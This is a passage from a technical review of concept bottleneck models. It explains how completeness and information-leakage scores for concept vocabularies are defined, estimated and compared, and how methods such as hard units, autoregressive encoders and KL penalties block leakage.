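Yeh and colleagues designed the score to explain networks that are already trained. They split a network at one layer, so that the first part turns the input into activations and the second part turns activations into an answer. A concept is a direction in activation space, and its score for an input measures how closely the activations match that direction. A small additional network, with 500 hidden units, learns to rebuild the activations from the concept scores. The unchanged second part then computes answers from the rebuilt activations, and A_C is the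 accuracy of those answers.

The completeness score measures how much of one network's accuracy the concepts explain, which can differ greatly from how well they cover the task. Suppose a network has learned to use wings and ignore tails. It identifies the right species half the time, and the concept "black wing" recovers all of that accuracy. The completeness score is (0.50 − 0.25)/(0.50 − 0.25) = 1, but the same vocabulary scores only 1/3 on coverage of the task.

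Feng and colleagues replace the true labels with the network's own predictions. They argue that how an applicant's profession affects a model's decision doesn't depend on whether borrowers repay their loans. With this change, a vocabulary can score below 1 even when it is complete for the task. For example, wing and tail together determine the species, but not which mistakes a network makes on blurred photographs.

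Someone choosing a vocabulary needs the version of the score that measures how well the concepts cover the task. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) obtain it by removing the network's layers from the score's formula and testing how well the concepts predict the true labels. They suggest labelling more concepts if the score is too low.

### True values and activations

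A completeness score computed from activations may include leakage. The leaking "black wing" unit lets a head identify all four species, so its completeness is 1, while the true values of the same concept score 1/3. Because training has encoded information about the tail in the wing unit, a designer who computed completeness from that unit would wrongly conclude that the vocabulary needs no tail concept.

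Completeness can be much higher when measured from soft scores than from yes/no values, even if the encoder never sees task labels. With 50% as the baseline, the completeness of Mahinpei and colleagues' 100 meaningless concepts for telling odd digits from even ones is 0.87 from the soft scores and 0.58 from the yes/no values, and only the yes/no figure describes the vocabulary.

Even 0.58 is a high score for meaningless concepts, so completeness measures coverage, not whether people can understand the concepts. Yeh and colleagues similarly argue that if the score is high but the concepts make no sense to people, the network may be relying on things that are hard to explain.

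In some newer models, a language model proposes the concepts, and a second model, trained to match images with text, scores each image against them. These models have no true concept values to test, so any completeness score has to be computed from activations. Parisini and colleagues recommend testing these methods for leakage on datasets where people have annotated the concepts.

### Heads that are too simple

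If a head can't compute the answer from the concepts, the result looks like a missing concept. For their experiment with linear heads, Parisini and colleagues added products of concepts to the rules that generate the answers in their three synthetic datasets. Linear heads trained on the true concept values then reached only 68.7% accuracy on the three-number task, 80.7% on the flat shapes and 85.9% on the 3D shapes, although the vocabularies were complete. These figures can't distinguish a weak head from an incomplete vocabulary, and neither can a leakage measurement, since both problems increase leakage.

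The result for the three-number task is doubtful. As printed, its new rule amounts to "the third number is positive, and so is at least one of the other two". A linear head can compute this by answering "yes" when c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ is at least 3, so the 68.7% must have another cause, such as poor training or a misprint in the rule. No linear head can compute the rules for the two shape datasets, however.

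Testing a larger head helps distinguish an incomplete vocabulary from a linear head that is too simple. If the larger head's accuracy on the true concept values rises to that of the unrestricted model, the vocabulary was sufficient and the linear head was the problem. Parisini and colleagues couldn't run this experiment on birds or skin lesions, because a linear head with the full vocabulary is already almost perfect on both tasks.

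The final model also needs a large enough head. Designers often prefer a linear head because users can see how much weight each concept carries. When the task isn't linear, Parisini and colleagues expect additional leakage to reduce that benefit, since the weights then apply to units that no longer represent only their concepts.

### Why the bird vocabulary counts as complete

Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every photograph of a bird species the same concept labels, which explains the perfect score on birds. A head only has to look up which species has a given set of labels, so it will succeed whatever the photographs show. They did not apply this vote to the knee X-rays.

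The same fact makes the reduced vocabulary easy to interpret. If several species share a profile, a head can get only one of them right, so an accuracy of 83.6% on 200 species corresponds to about 167 distinct profiles. This correspondence would rarely hold for a real vocabulary with labels for individual images, since a bird may hide its wing and annotators may disagree about its colour.

### Scoring vocabularies with image-level labels

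Verghese and colleagues used the original labels for individual photographs, and their results look very different. To get vocabularies of equal size that left out different amounts of information, they drew 210 sets of 50 attributes from the 312 available. They first trained a linear classifier on all 312 and ranked the attributes by the size of their weights. Some draws favoured highly ranked attributes, some favoured low-ranked ones, and some treated all attributes alike.

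They then trained a linear classifier on the true values of each set and calculated a pre-model incompleteness score, so called because it requires no concept model:

Ω = Ĥ(Y|C) / Ĥ(Y)

The numerator of Ω is the classifier's best cross-entropy on validation images. The denominator is the cross-entropy of a classifier that uses only how common each species is. A score of 0 means that the concepts fully determine the species, and a score of 1 means that they don't help predict it. In the black-wing example, 1 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty remains, so Ω is 0.5. The completeness score in that example is 1/3. The two scores don't add up to 1 because Ω measures uncertainty and completeness measures accuracy.

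Verghese and colleagues sorted the candidates into ten groups by score and drew eight from each. These 80 vocabularies had scores from 0.597 to 0.863. The uncertainty over 200 species is about 7.6 bits. The best vocabulary leaves about 4.6 bits, equivalent to a choice among 24 equally likely species, and the worst leaves 6.6 bits, or about 97 species. By contrast, 22 attributes with majority labels were enough to identify most birds.

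These scores probably overstate how much the vocabularies leave out. With a linear classifier, any interaction between attributes counts as missing information. The labels for single photographs also contain many annotation errors, which raise Ω even for attributes that the vocabulary includes. Verghese and colleagues describe Ω as a measure based on a trained classifier, not a literal fraction of information. It is more useful for ranking vocabularies on the same dataset, and they found that correcting concepts did more harm when Ω was higher.

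Ω also estimates H(Y|C), not I(Y;X|C), so it includes uncertainty that the image could not resolve. If the tissue in the biopsy example contained no trace of metastases, Ω would be high even though nothing could leak. Subtracting the cross-entropy of a classifier that receives both the image and the concepts would correct for this.

### Scores depend on the data

Any of these scores can change with the data, even if the vocabulary and the task stay the same. In the three-number task, the two named signs determine the answer only when they agree. If the numbers are independent, the signs agree half the time and the concepts allow 75% accuracy. Parisini and colleagues gave each pair of numbers a correlation of 0.25, so the signs agree about 58% of the time, and they measured 78.6% accuracy. A correlation of 0.75 would raise accuracy to about 88.5%. Completeness rises from 0.50 to 0.57 to 0.77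 across these cases, although the third sign is missing from the vocabulary in all of them.

In the extreme case, suppose every black-winged bird in the training region has a forked tail and no other bird does. "Black wing" then identifies the species perfectly, so completeness is 1 and leaking information about the tail would not improve the model's predictions. In a region where wings and tails vary independently, the same vocabulary has a completeness of 1/3. A hospital that adopts a model developed elsewhere would therefore have to label the concepts in some of its own cases and recalculate completeness.

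## Testing whether named units carry extra information

Neither a completeness score nor concept accuracy shows whether a trained model has stored the missing information in its units. In the black-wing example, the exact unit and the leaking unit both have 100% concept accuracy, but only the leaking unit carries information about the tail.

Comparing task accuracy as well doesn't solve the problem. Parisini and colleagues list pairs of models with nearly equal concept and task scores that behave very differently once someone corrects their concepts. In the pair for the 3D shapes, one model had an intervention score of 0.000, which means that after correction it was as accurate as a head trained on the true concept values. The other scored 0.674, so it was still far less accurate than that head.

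### How much a unit reveals about the answer

Concepts-task leakage (CTL) compares each unit with the true value of its concept. For unit i it is

CTL_i = I(Ĉ_i;Y)/H(Y) − I(C_i;Y)/H(Y)

where Ĉ_i is the unit's output and C_i is the true concept value. Dividing by H(Y) turns both terms into shares of the total uncertainty about the answer. The leaking "black wing" unit identifies all four species and so supplies 2 of the 2 bits, while the true wing colour supplies only 1. Its CTL is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. An exact unit scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Espinosa Zarlenga defines task leakage by the same comparison, without the division.

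A model's CTL is the average of its units' scores, so a large leak in one unit may barely raise it. If one of the 112 bird units scored 0.5 and the others scored 0, the model's CTL would be about 0.004. Individual unit scores are therefore worth reporting too.

Because CTL subtracts one total from another, a loss of information can also cancel a gain. Suppose the "black wing" unit outputs 1 for a forked tail and 0 for a plain one, whatever the wings look like. It supplies 1 bit about the species, the same as the true wing colour, so its CTL is 0. Here the fault shows up in concept accuracy, which drops to 50%. A low CTL is reassuring only if the unit also predicts its own concept well.

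Interconcept leakage (ICL) measures how much more information two units carry about each other than the true values of their concepts do, averaged over pairs of concepts. Suppose the vocabulary also names "forked tail", and its unit always matches the true value. Wings and tails are independent, so their true values share no information. But the leaking wing unit shares 1 bit with the tail unit, and that bit is interconcept leakage. It also counts towards CTL because the tail helps determine the species, so adding the two scores would count some information twice.

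ICL compares only concepts in the vocabulary. When "black wing" is the only named concept, ICL has no pair to compare, so only CTL can detect information about the tail.

### Estimating the scores from data

A soft unit rarely outputs exactly the same value twice, so counting how often each value occurs with each species doesn't work. Parisini and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour method with three neighbours instead. When the answer is a class, it works roughly like this. For each photograph, the method finds the three photographs of the same species with the closest outputs, and then counts how many photographs of any species lie within that distance. Apart from small corrections for sample size, the estimate is the average of

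log₂ (share of the species among these neighbours / share of the species in the whole dataset)

In a set of 1,000 photographs, with 250 of each species, outputs near 0.3 all come from the same species, so its share among the neighbours is 1, compared with 1/4 overall. The estimate is therefore log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the unit carried only wing colour and random noise, about half of the neighbours would belong to the other species with the same wing colour, and the estimate would be log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

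A designer can check the estimate by shuffling a unit's outputs among birds with the same true wing colour. This removes any extra information the outputs carry about the tail but preserves their relationship to wing colour. If CTL stays clearly above zero after shuffling, that extra information cannot be the reason.

The method has trouble with models that represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. A window must cover 0.3% of the range to enclose 3 of 1,000 points spread evenly along a line. With 16 dimensions, it must cover about 70% of the range in every dimension. The neighbours then differ a lot from the photograph, which biases the estimate by an amount that depends on the number of dimensions. A CTL calculated from vectors is therefore not comparable with one calculated from single numbers.

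### Testing with corrections

An intervention is a more direct test because it overwrites whatever a unit carries. In the black-wing example, correction sets the unit to exactly 0 or 1. For a forked-tailed bird without black wings, the unit's value changes from 0.3 to 0, and the head then misclassifies the bird as the plain-tailed species. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although every unit was already on the correct side of 0.5 before correction.

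Parisini and colleagues' intervention score, S_int, compares the fully corrected model's accuracy with that of a head trained on the true concept values. It is zero when the two match and rises as the corrected model does worse than the head. In the example, a head trained on the true wing colour also reaches only 50%, so S_int is 0. The fall in accuracy from 100% to 50% shows how much the model relied on the leak, while S_int measures how well the model uses the named concepts once it has their true values.

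A two-unit model has a bad S_int if its vocabulary names both wing and tail, its wing unit leaks the tail as before, and its head ignores the tail unit. Accuracy is again 100% before correction and 50% after it, because correction erases the only tail information that the head uses. A head trained on the true values of both concepts would reach 100%, so the corrected model falls 50 percentage points short. This model is contrived, since leaking the tail has no benefit if the tail unit already works. But Parisini and colleagues found something similar at low λ, when a unit followed the answer more closely than its own concept even though the vocabulary was complete.

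S_int can therefore be perfect when a leak supplies exactly what the vocabulary lacks. Parisini and colleagues describe interventions as a test for leakage with perfect specificity and poor sensitivity, meaning that a bad result always indicates leakage but a good result doesn't rule it out. They also found that the score fails for concept vectors. Because the score is computed after correcting all concepts at once, it misses the harm that Verghese and colleagues observed when users correct only some of them.

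The claim of perfect specificity doesn't hold for every design. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a synthetic benchmark in which models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. In one experiment, the head was a logistic regression trained on true concept values, with its weight for "has knees" constrained to zero even though the true rule uses knees. Correcting every concept improved this model by only 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 without the constraint. The constrained model would do worse than an unconstrained head trained on true values because of the missing weight, not because of a leak.

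### Giving a model its own rounded predictions

Skirzyński and colleagues also replaced units with the model's own predictions, rounded to yes or no. Rounding never flips a concept's yes/no value, so if accuracy drops, the model must have relied on something other than those values. In the black-wing example, rounding has the same effect as correction, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The test needs task labels but no concept labels, so it is practical to run on a deployed model.

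A drop in accuracy can mean that rounding removed information, or that the head can't handle inputs of exactly 0 and 1. Training a new head on the rounded values helps distinguish the two. With one wing unit, the new head still reaches only 50%, so rounding removed the information. If a second unit carries exact tail information, the new head reaches 100%, which shows that the old head wasn't using the information available in that unit.

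The change in accuracy depends on what the head uses, whereas CTL depends only on what the units contain. In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) quantify leakage with another measure that focuses on decisions, Irrelevant Concept Contribution. They define leakage as a decision that relevant information does not support. They compared bottlenecks, training strategies and decision processes, and found that models can match the best image classifiers on common datasets while using only relevant concepts that contribute positively.

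The units of relevant concepts could still carry extra information despite this finding. "Black wing" is relevant to all four species in the example, so a measure of what irrelevant concepts contribute would presumably miss the tail information in its unit.

### Measuring all units together

CTL examines units one at a time, but the head reads them together. Makonnen and colleagues therefore measure

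I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

where Ĉ now stands for all the units. This is how much the units would still reveal about the answer to someone who already knows the true value of every concept. The leaking wing unit scores 1 bit. So does the unit that outputs the tail instead of the wing, although its CTL is 0, because knowing the true wing colour doesn't make the tail any less informative.

The encoder computes the units from the input, so this quantity cannot exceed I(Y;X|C), the information missing from the vocabulary. Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing it by that amount. In the example the ratio is 1, so the unit carries everything the vocabulary leaves out. But when the vocabulary is complete, their measure is zero no matter how badly the units mix their concepts.

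| Hypothetical model | CTL | I(Y;Ĉ\|C) | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction | Accuracy of a head on true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wing unit | 0 | 0 bits | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Leaking wing unit | 0.5 | 1 bit | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Leaking wing unit, with an exact tail unit that the head ignores | 0.25 | 0 bits | 100% | 50% | 100% |

CTL is lower in the last row than in the row above only because it averages over two units. Makonnen and colleagues' measure is zero in the last row even though corrections do more damage than they should, and S_int is zero in the middle row even though the leak supplies half of the information about the species. A designer therefore needs more than one measure to tell both whether the model uses unnamed information and whether it responds properly to corrections.

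Makonnen and colleagues estimate their measure from the cross-entropies of two classifiers, as in the estimate of I(Y;X|C), except that the second classifier receives the units in place of the input. Both classifiers must be well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assign match how often they are right. Suppose a classifier predicts a yes/no answer correctly 90% of the time but always assigns its prediction a probability of 99%. Its cross-entropy is 0.68 bits, compared with 0.47 if it assigned 90%. If only the second classifier is overconfident in this way, the estimated leakage will be 0.21 bits too low. Makonnen and colleagues correct for overconfidence by rescaling the classifiers' scores.

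The estimator was tested on synthetic units with 30 set levels of leakage (unnamed information), in datasets of 500 to 10,000 examples. The estimates fell as the true leakage fell in nearly all settings. Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) followed the trend most reliably. Random forests did worst and often gave negative estimates, which are impossible in theory, probably because the second classifier has more inputs and can overfit them, so it predicts worse than the first. This ranking of classifiers comes from synthetic data alone, so a designer with real images should try several.

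*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes another joint measure, called LEAK. It first sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, from weakest to strongest.

LEAK compares two linear classifiers, one trained on the true values of the concepts and one on the predicted values. It repeats the comparison for a growing number of concepts, starting with the least relevant, because their true values are of little help and leaks are therefore easier to find. The score is zero if the predictions never do better than the true values, and a value near 1 indicates heavy leakage.

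Linear classifiers can understate a leak, though. Suppose the task were only to say whether the tail is forked, and the correct answers for the leaking unit's outputs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 alternated between "no" and "yes". A linear classifier, which can place only one threshold, would be right for at most three of the four species, while a classifier with three thresholds would be right for all of them.

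Joint measures matter most when the leak is spread over many units. Suppose a model has a "black wing" unit, whose output is slightly higher whenever the bird faces left, and a "long beak" unit, whose output is slightly higher if the bird either faces left or has a forked tail, but not both. If half of the birds face left regardless of species, neither shift alone carries information about the tail, and the two shifts are independent of each other. CTL and ICL are both zero, but a head that compares the two shifts can recover the tail exactly. Training is unlikely to produce such an exact code. Weak leaks that add up are more realistic, as in the experiment with 100 meaningless concepts.

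### The impurity scores

Two older scores, both from *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023), measure only relations among concepts. The oracle impurity score compares how well each unit predicts each concept, measured by AUC, with how well the true concept values do. If the true wing colour predicts the tail with an AUC of 0.5 but the wing unit predicts it with an AUC of 1, the wing unit is impure.

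With "black wing" as the only named concept, the table has a single entry. The leaking unit and the true value both predict wing colour perfectly, so the oracle score is zero even though the unit leaks 1 bit. The score has no entry for unnamed concepts, so it is a poor test for an incomplete vocabulary.

The niche impurity score detects information that is spread over several units. For each concept, it excludes the "niche", the units most closely related to that concept, and measures how well the remaining units together predict the concept. It averages the result over all concepts and different niche sizes. A score of 0.5 means the remaining units do no better than chance. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), a score of 1 suggests that information about the concepts is dispersed across many units.

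The niche score evaluates units jointly, which is an advantage over ICL, but it doesn't subtract the information that the true values of related concepts would provide. Birds with black wings often have black tails too. If the "black tail" unit falls outside the niche of "black wing", it will help predict wing colour even if both units are exact. Like the oracle score, the niche score also doesn't account for anything outside the vocabulary.

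Parisini and colleagues checked how well the scores predict S_int. The correlation for CTL ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across datasets, while the oracle score's correlation on the skin lesions was −0.06, so it predicted nothing there. This is good evidence that CTL detects leaks that spoil corrections. It is weaker evidence that CTL detects leaks that only fill a gap in the vocabulary, because S_int can be zero for those. Part of the correlation may also come from λ, since a larger λ tends to reduce leakage and keep units close to the values that corrections use.

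None of these scores shows which part of an image a unit depends on. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) compares models of different depths on pictures of two objects. Features outside a concept's own region affected its prediction much more in some models than in others, but both impurity scores indicated no impurity in any of them. The scores compare predictions with true concept values, and a unit can predict the right value from the wrong part of the image. Detecting this requires changing parts of the image and checking which units' outputs change.

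### Information that bypasses the units

A leakage score for the units is also uninformative if the model doesn't compute its answer from them. Skirzyński and colleagues calculated CTL and ICL for four designs on the robot task. A concept embedding model represents each concept with a learned vector, and a probabilistic model represents it with a probability distribution. The energy-based model uses the same encoding of the image to detect concepts and to predict the answer.

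The last two columns of the table show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from replacing predicted concepts with either the model's own rounded predictions or the true values. Each change covers only the robots selected for correction and is an average over correcting up to one, up to three and all concepts.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Own rounded predictions | True values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
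| Standard bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

Until someone corrects a concept, the energy-based model predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Its units therefore don't explain its answer, even though they look almost free of leakage by CTL and ICL. Giving the model its own rounded concept predictions forces it to use the concepts, and its accuracy drops by 6 points. The drop was 40 to 45 points on three vocabularies that software had chosen or labelled.

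The standard bottleneck shows the opposite pattern. Its CTL is above zero, but rounding its predictions didn't change its accuracy, so its head didn't use any extra information the units carried. The leakage scores come from one training run per design, so small differences between them are unreliable. The vocabulary names only six of the ten foot shapes, but the other four appear only in the test images, so the scores don't show how these designs respond to a gap in the training data.

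### Uncertainty and label errors

A unit can score above zero even if it represents its concept correctly. Suppose forked-tailed birds always face the camera and hide their wings, while plain-tailed birds always show them. A unit that outputs the correct probability for wing colour gives 0 or 1 for plain-tailed birds and 0.5 for forked-tailed ones. These three values supply 1.5 of the 2 bits about the species, so CTL is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Makonnen and colleagues' measure is 1 bit, the same as for the leaking unit, because someone who knows the true wing colour can tell the tail type from whether the unit outputs 0.5.

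Lockhart and colleagues demonstrated this effect, and it counts as leakage by the usual definition. But a user would be right to read 0.5 as "the wing is not visible" and wrong to read the leaking unit's 0.3 as doubt about the wing.

Checking calibration helps tell the two situations apart. If a unit's output is a probability, about 30% of the photographs for which it outputs about 0.3 should show black wings. For the leaking unit none of them do, so its 0.3 isn't a probability. The check is weaker when the wing is hidden and the unit outputs 0.45 for a plain tail and 0.55 for a forked one. Both values are within 5 percentage points of the correct 50%, so a designer would need many photographs to detect the error, although a head can use the two values to tell the tails apart.

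Errors in the concept labels also raise the scores. If annotators get wing colour wrong at random in 10% of photographs, their labels supply only 0.53 bits about the species instead of 1. An encoder that averages out these errors and always recognises wing colour correctly supplies the full bit, so its CTL is about 0.23 even though it carries only wing colour. When labels describe individual photographs, as the original CUB labels do, a designer should therefore have experts relabel a sample before treating a moderate score as proof of a leak.

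## Blocking the extra information

The strictest response to an incomplete vocabulary is to leave it incomplete and stop the named units from carrying anything except their concepts. The model then can't use the information that the vocabulary leaves out, so its accuracy in the black-wing example falls back to 50%.

### Hard units and independent training

The oldest method combines independent training with hard units. In independent training, task errors never reach the encoder, so it isn't rewarded for leaking. The head is trained only on true concept values of 0 and 1, so it never learns what a difference between 0.1 and 0.3 might mean. Hard units round both of those outputs to the same "no", so the difference between them can't carry extra information. If the rounded unit always equals the true concept value, I(Y;Ĉ|C) is zero.

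Rounding helps only if the head has no other source of information. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) rounded the concept predictions of several bird models. The plain bottleneck lost substantial accuracy, while accuracy barely changed in models with a second route from the image to the head.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, draw a hard unit's yes/no value at random many times, using the encoder's probability as the chance of a yes. They run the head on each draw and average the answers. For a bird at 0.3, 30% of the draws have a black wing, so the average gives 35% to each of the two species without black wings and 15% to each of the two with them. The average still reflects the model's uncertainty about the wing, but the plain-tailed and fork-tailed species stay tied, so the tail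 information in the 0.3 doesn't reach the answer.

Simple rounding discards that doubt, even though the doubt can be useful. Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep it by running the encoder repeatedly with random neurons switched off, rounding each prediction and averaging the rounded values. This raised accuracy from 51.9% to 95.2% on the data where an undeterminable concept reveals the class. On the four clusters that resemble the black-wing example, accuracy stayed at chance (49.7%). Averaging the *unrounded* predictions gave 83.7% on those clusters, which shows that the extra information was leaking again.

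But an average of rounded values is still a graded number, so it can show how close an image lies to the boundary between "yes" and "no". When Lockhart and colleagues moved two of the four clusters close to the boundary, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 59.5%. They count this as a proper use of uncertainty, although it is leakage by the usual definition.

### Predicting concepts one after another

Hard models can lose accuracy even when the vocabulary is complete. With all 112 bird concepts, Havasi and colleagues' hard model identified 79.5% of the birds, against 82.7% for their best jointly trained soft model. They blame the encoder, which predicts each concept separately. Suppose a wing in poor light is equally likely to be grey or brown. Sampling the two colours separately marks the wing as both a quarter of the time and as neither another quarter, and the head's training data included no such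 birds.

Their remedy is an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order and takes its earlier predictions into account:

p(c|x) = p(c₁|x) × p(c₂|x, c₁) × … × p(c_K|x, c₁, …, c_{K−1})

Once the encoder has drawn "grey wing", it gives "brown wing" almost no chance. It still learns only from concept labels, so making each prediction depend on earlier ones doesn't let in information about the task. The share of bird photographs with all 112 concepts predicted correctly rose from 68.0% to 81.4%, and species accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7%. A joint soft model with λ = 0.01 predicted all the concepts correctly for only 0.1% of photographs but still named the species correctly for 82.1%.

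Corrections take more work in this design. If a person confirms "brown wing" and the encoder has already drawn "grey wing", the earlier draw should change too. Havasi and colleagues fix the corrected concepts, draw the others, and weight each draw by the probability the encoder gave to the corrected values, so draws with a grey wing get almost no weight. Training is also slower. On a hospital dataset, where the model predicts a patient's risk score from concepts such as "severe fever", each pass through the data took 173 seconds instead of 27.

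Both vocabularies in these comparisons were complete. Predicting concepts in order recovers accuracy that the model lost to inconsistent predictions, but it can't recover information about a tail if the vocabulary has no concept for it.

### Accuracy as the vocabulary shrinks

In Espinosa Zarlenga's bird experiments, missing concepts hurt independently trained models most. For his standard incomplete task, he randomly kept 7 of the 28 attribute groups, which left 22 concepts. An independent soft model with a linear head reached 47.6% on this task.

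Two other experiments show that the gap between independent and joint training widens when concepts are removed. With all 112 concepts, Havasi and colleagues' independent soft model reached 72.8% and their joint model 82.7%, a gap of 10 percentage points that is not due to missing concepts. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, kept 45 concepts and found 53.7% and 72.3% respectively, a gap of 19 points. Both joint models used λ = 0.1. The papers used different encoders and heads, so only the gaps are comparable, and only roughly.

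The 47.6% is also far below the 83.6% that Parisini and colleagues' head reached from the true values of 22 bird concepts. The two papers may have kept different concepts, but encoder errors probably explain most of the difference. A wrong wing colour among 112 concepts leaves plenty of other evidence, but one wrong value among 22 can turn one species' profile into another's. Blocking can therefore reduce accuracy much more than a completeness score calculated from true values suggests.

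### A penalty on everything except the concept

Rounding limits what the head can read and leaves the encoder's scores as they were. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, change the scores themselves. They argue that ordinary concept supervision requires a unit to contain its concept but never requires it to contain nothing else. Their training loss adds a term for the second requirement:

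L_y + β Σ_j L_{c,j} + γ Σ_j D_KL( p(z_j|x) ‖ q(z_j|c_j) )

The first term penalises wrong answers and the second penalises wrong concept predictions, so β has the same role as λ. In the third term, z_j is the value of unit j. During training, it equals the encoder's output for the input x plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and p(z_j|x) is the resulting bell curve. q(z_j|c_j) is a bell curve with the same standard deviation, but it depends only on the true concept value. It is centred on 3 if the concept is present and on −3 if it is absent.

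The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far the first curve is from the second. For two bell curves of equal width, it equals half the squared distance between the encoder's output and its target of 3 or −3. Its average is an upper bound on I(Z_j;X|C_j), the information the unit holds about the input beyond its concept. If the average is zero, all black-winged birds produce the same curve, so the unit carries no information about their tails.

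For yes/no concepts, the third term is a regression of the unit on its label, and it penalizes overshooting as much as undershooting. This stops logit units from carrying extra information in how far they overshoot. Outputs of −10, −5, 5 and 10 for the four species barely raise the concept loss, but their mean divergence is 13.25 nats.

The bound also implies a limit on γ. Suppose the wing unit outputs −3.5 for a plain tail and −2.5 for a forked one. The divergence is 0.125 nats, and because the noise blurs the two values, the head receives only about 0.11 nats of information about the tail. A wider gap, with outputs of −5 and −1, raises the divergence to 2 nats but can't lower the task loss by more than 0.693. In general, a leak never lowers the task loss by more than it adds to the divergence, so leaking shouldn't reduce the total loss once γ reaches 1.

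The experiments don't fit this limit. At γ = 1, the model for 3D shapes still had perfect task accuracy, although its concepts support an accuracy of only about 30%. Perhaps the code averages the penalty over the units, which would make it weaker than the formula suggests. A designer should choose γ by measuring leakage rather than copying a published value.

Almudévar and colleagues deleted concepts from five datasets. Their leakage score measures how much the units reveal about a deleted concept beyond what the true named concepts already reveal. It is the share of the remaining uncertainty about the deleted concept that the units resolve, averaged over the deleted concepts that matter for the task.

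| Dataset | Leakage, standard model | Leakage, highest γ | Task accuracy, standard model | Task accuracy, highest γ | Task accuracy, hard autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% | 24.2% |
| 3D shapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% | 29.7% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% | 75.5% |
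| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% | 89.9% |

As expected from the black-wing example, the penalty eliminates leakage on the two artificial datasets, and accuracy falls to about the level of a hard model because the named concepts don't carry enough information for higher accuracy. The evidence from photographs is weaker. The drop on birds is about as large as the variation between training runs, and on CIFAR-10 the penalty removes almost no leakage.

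Almudévar and colleagues suggest that highly varied images need a more powerful encoder. Uncertain concepts may be part of the reason. The CIFAR-10 models predict only 85% of concept values correctly. When a concept is equally likely to be present or absent, the output with the lowest penalty is 0, halfway between the targets. An output of 0 therefore carries the information that the image was ambiguous, and no value of γ removes that information.

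The leakage score can also miss extra information stored in the units. At the lowest γ, leakage on the 3D shapes was only 2.5%, but accuracy was still 100%. The deleted concepts there were floor and wall colour, and the answer was the object's shape. The encoder has access to the shape, so it can store the answer in the units without storing either colour. A leakage test should therefore check for the answer as well as the missing concepts.

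The penalty had little effect on concept accuracy, which fell from 96.3% to 95.8% on birds. It also provides natural values for corrections, since the head was trained on the "yes" and "no" target values. On birds and CIFAR-10, correcting many concepts could increase the standard model's error. When a person corrected only some concepts, models with a low or medium γ gained the most, more than the hard models did. A high γ helped only when a person corrected many. On the animals, where every model leaked little, the methods performed almost identically.

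### Finding where soft values help

A designer may prefer to block leakage in general and allow it only where the vocabulary fails, if she can see where it fails. Ragkousis and Parbhoo do this with decision trees. They define leakage as I(y;ĉ|c), the information about the answer that the soft concepts provide beyond what the hard ones provide. Makonnen and colleagues use the same measure.

They first train a tree on the true yes/no values, with a minimum number of examples in each final group, or leaf. In the black-wing example, this tree splits only on the wing concept and ends in two leaves, each holding two species. They then try to extend each leaf with a second tree, which receives the encoder's probabilities for the concepts already used on the path to that leaf and yes/no values for the others. The minimum leaf size stays the same, so a new split should be possible only because a probability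 contains information that its yes/no value lacks.

The information gain of a split measures the leak. If the split divides a leaf s into s₁ and s₂, the gain is

H(y_s) − [ |s₁|/|s| × H(y_{s₁}) + |s₂|/|s| × H(y_{s₂}) ]

Among the birds without black wings, the leaking unit outputs 0.1 or 0.3. A split at 0.2 separates the two species, for an information gain of 1 bit. With an exact unit, no such split is possible, so a user knows that the answer for that leaf is a guess between two species.

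Ragkousis and Parbhoo's clearest result comes from a task that distinguishes handwritten sixes, eights and nines by length, thickness and width. The first tree had 15 leaves. With an encoder trained only on concept labels, soft values extended three of them, and the largest gain was 0.230 bits. With a jointly trained encoder, they extended six, and the gains reached 0.968 bits. In one leaf, accuracy rose from 39% to 82%. Training on task errors evidently put far more information into the units than incidental leakage did, and it did so for particular groups of digits.

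With a vocabulary of 45 bird concepts, one leaf held two woodpecker species that the yes/no values couldn't separate. The second tree separated them by whether the encoder gave "solid breast pattern" a probability above 70%. A user can understand this split because a breast can look more or less solid. Ragkousis and Parbhoo also found that the total gain fell as they added concepts to the bird vocabulary.

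The method finds only part of the leakage that a soft model can use. On these birds, the hard tree reached 46.5% accuracy and the extended tree 47.4%, while a tree that received soft values from its first split reached 55.6%. A small gain, such as the 0.006 bits in one digit leaf, could be chance, because the tree uses whichever threshold works best. Shuffling the probabilities within the leaf and splitting again would show how large a gain chance alone produces.

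### Whether hard units can still be repurposed

Havasi and colleagues trained their hard models independently. Parisini and colleagues did too, and their hard models had leakage scores close to zero. These results show that rounding and independent training work in combination, but they don't show that rounding alone would be enough if task errors could reach the encoder.

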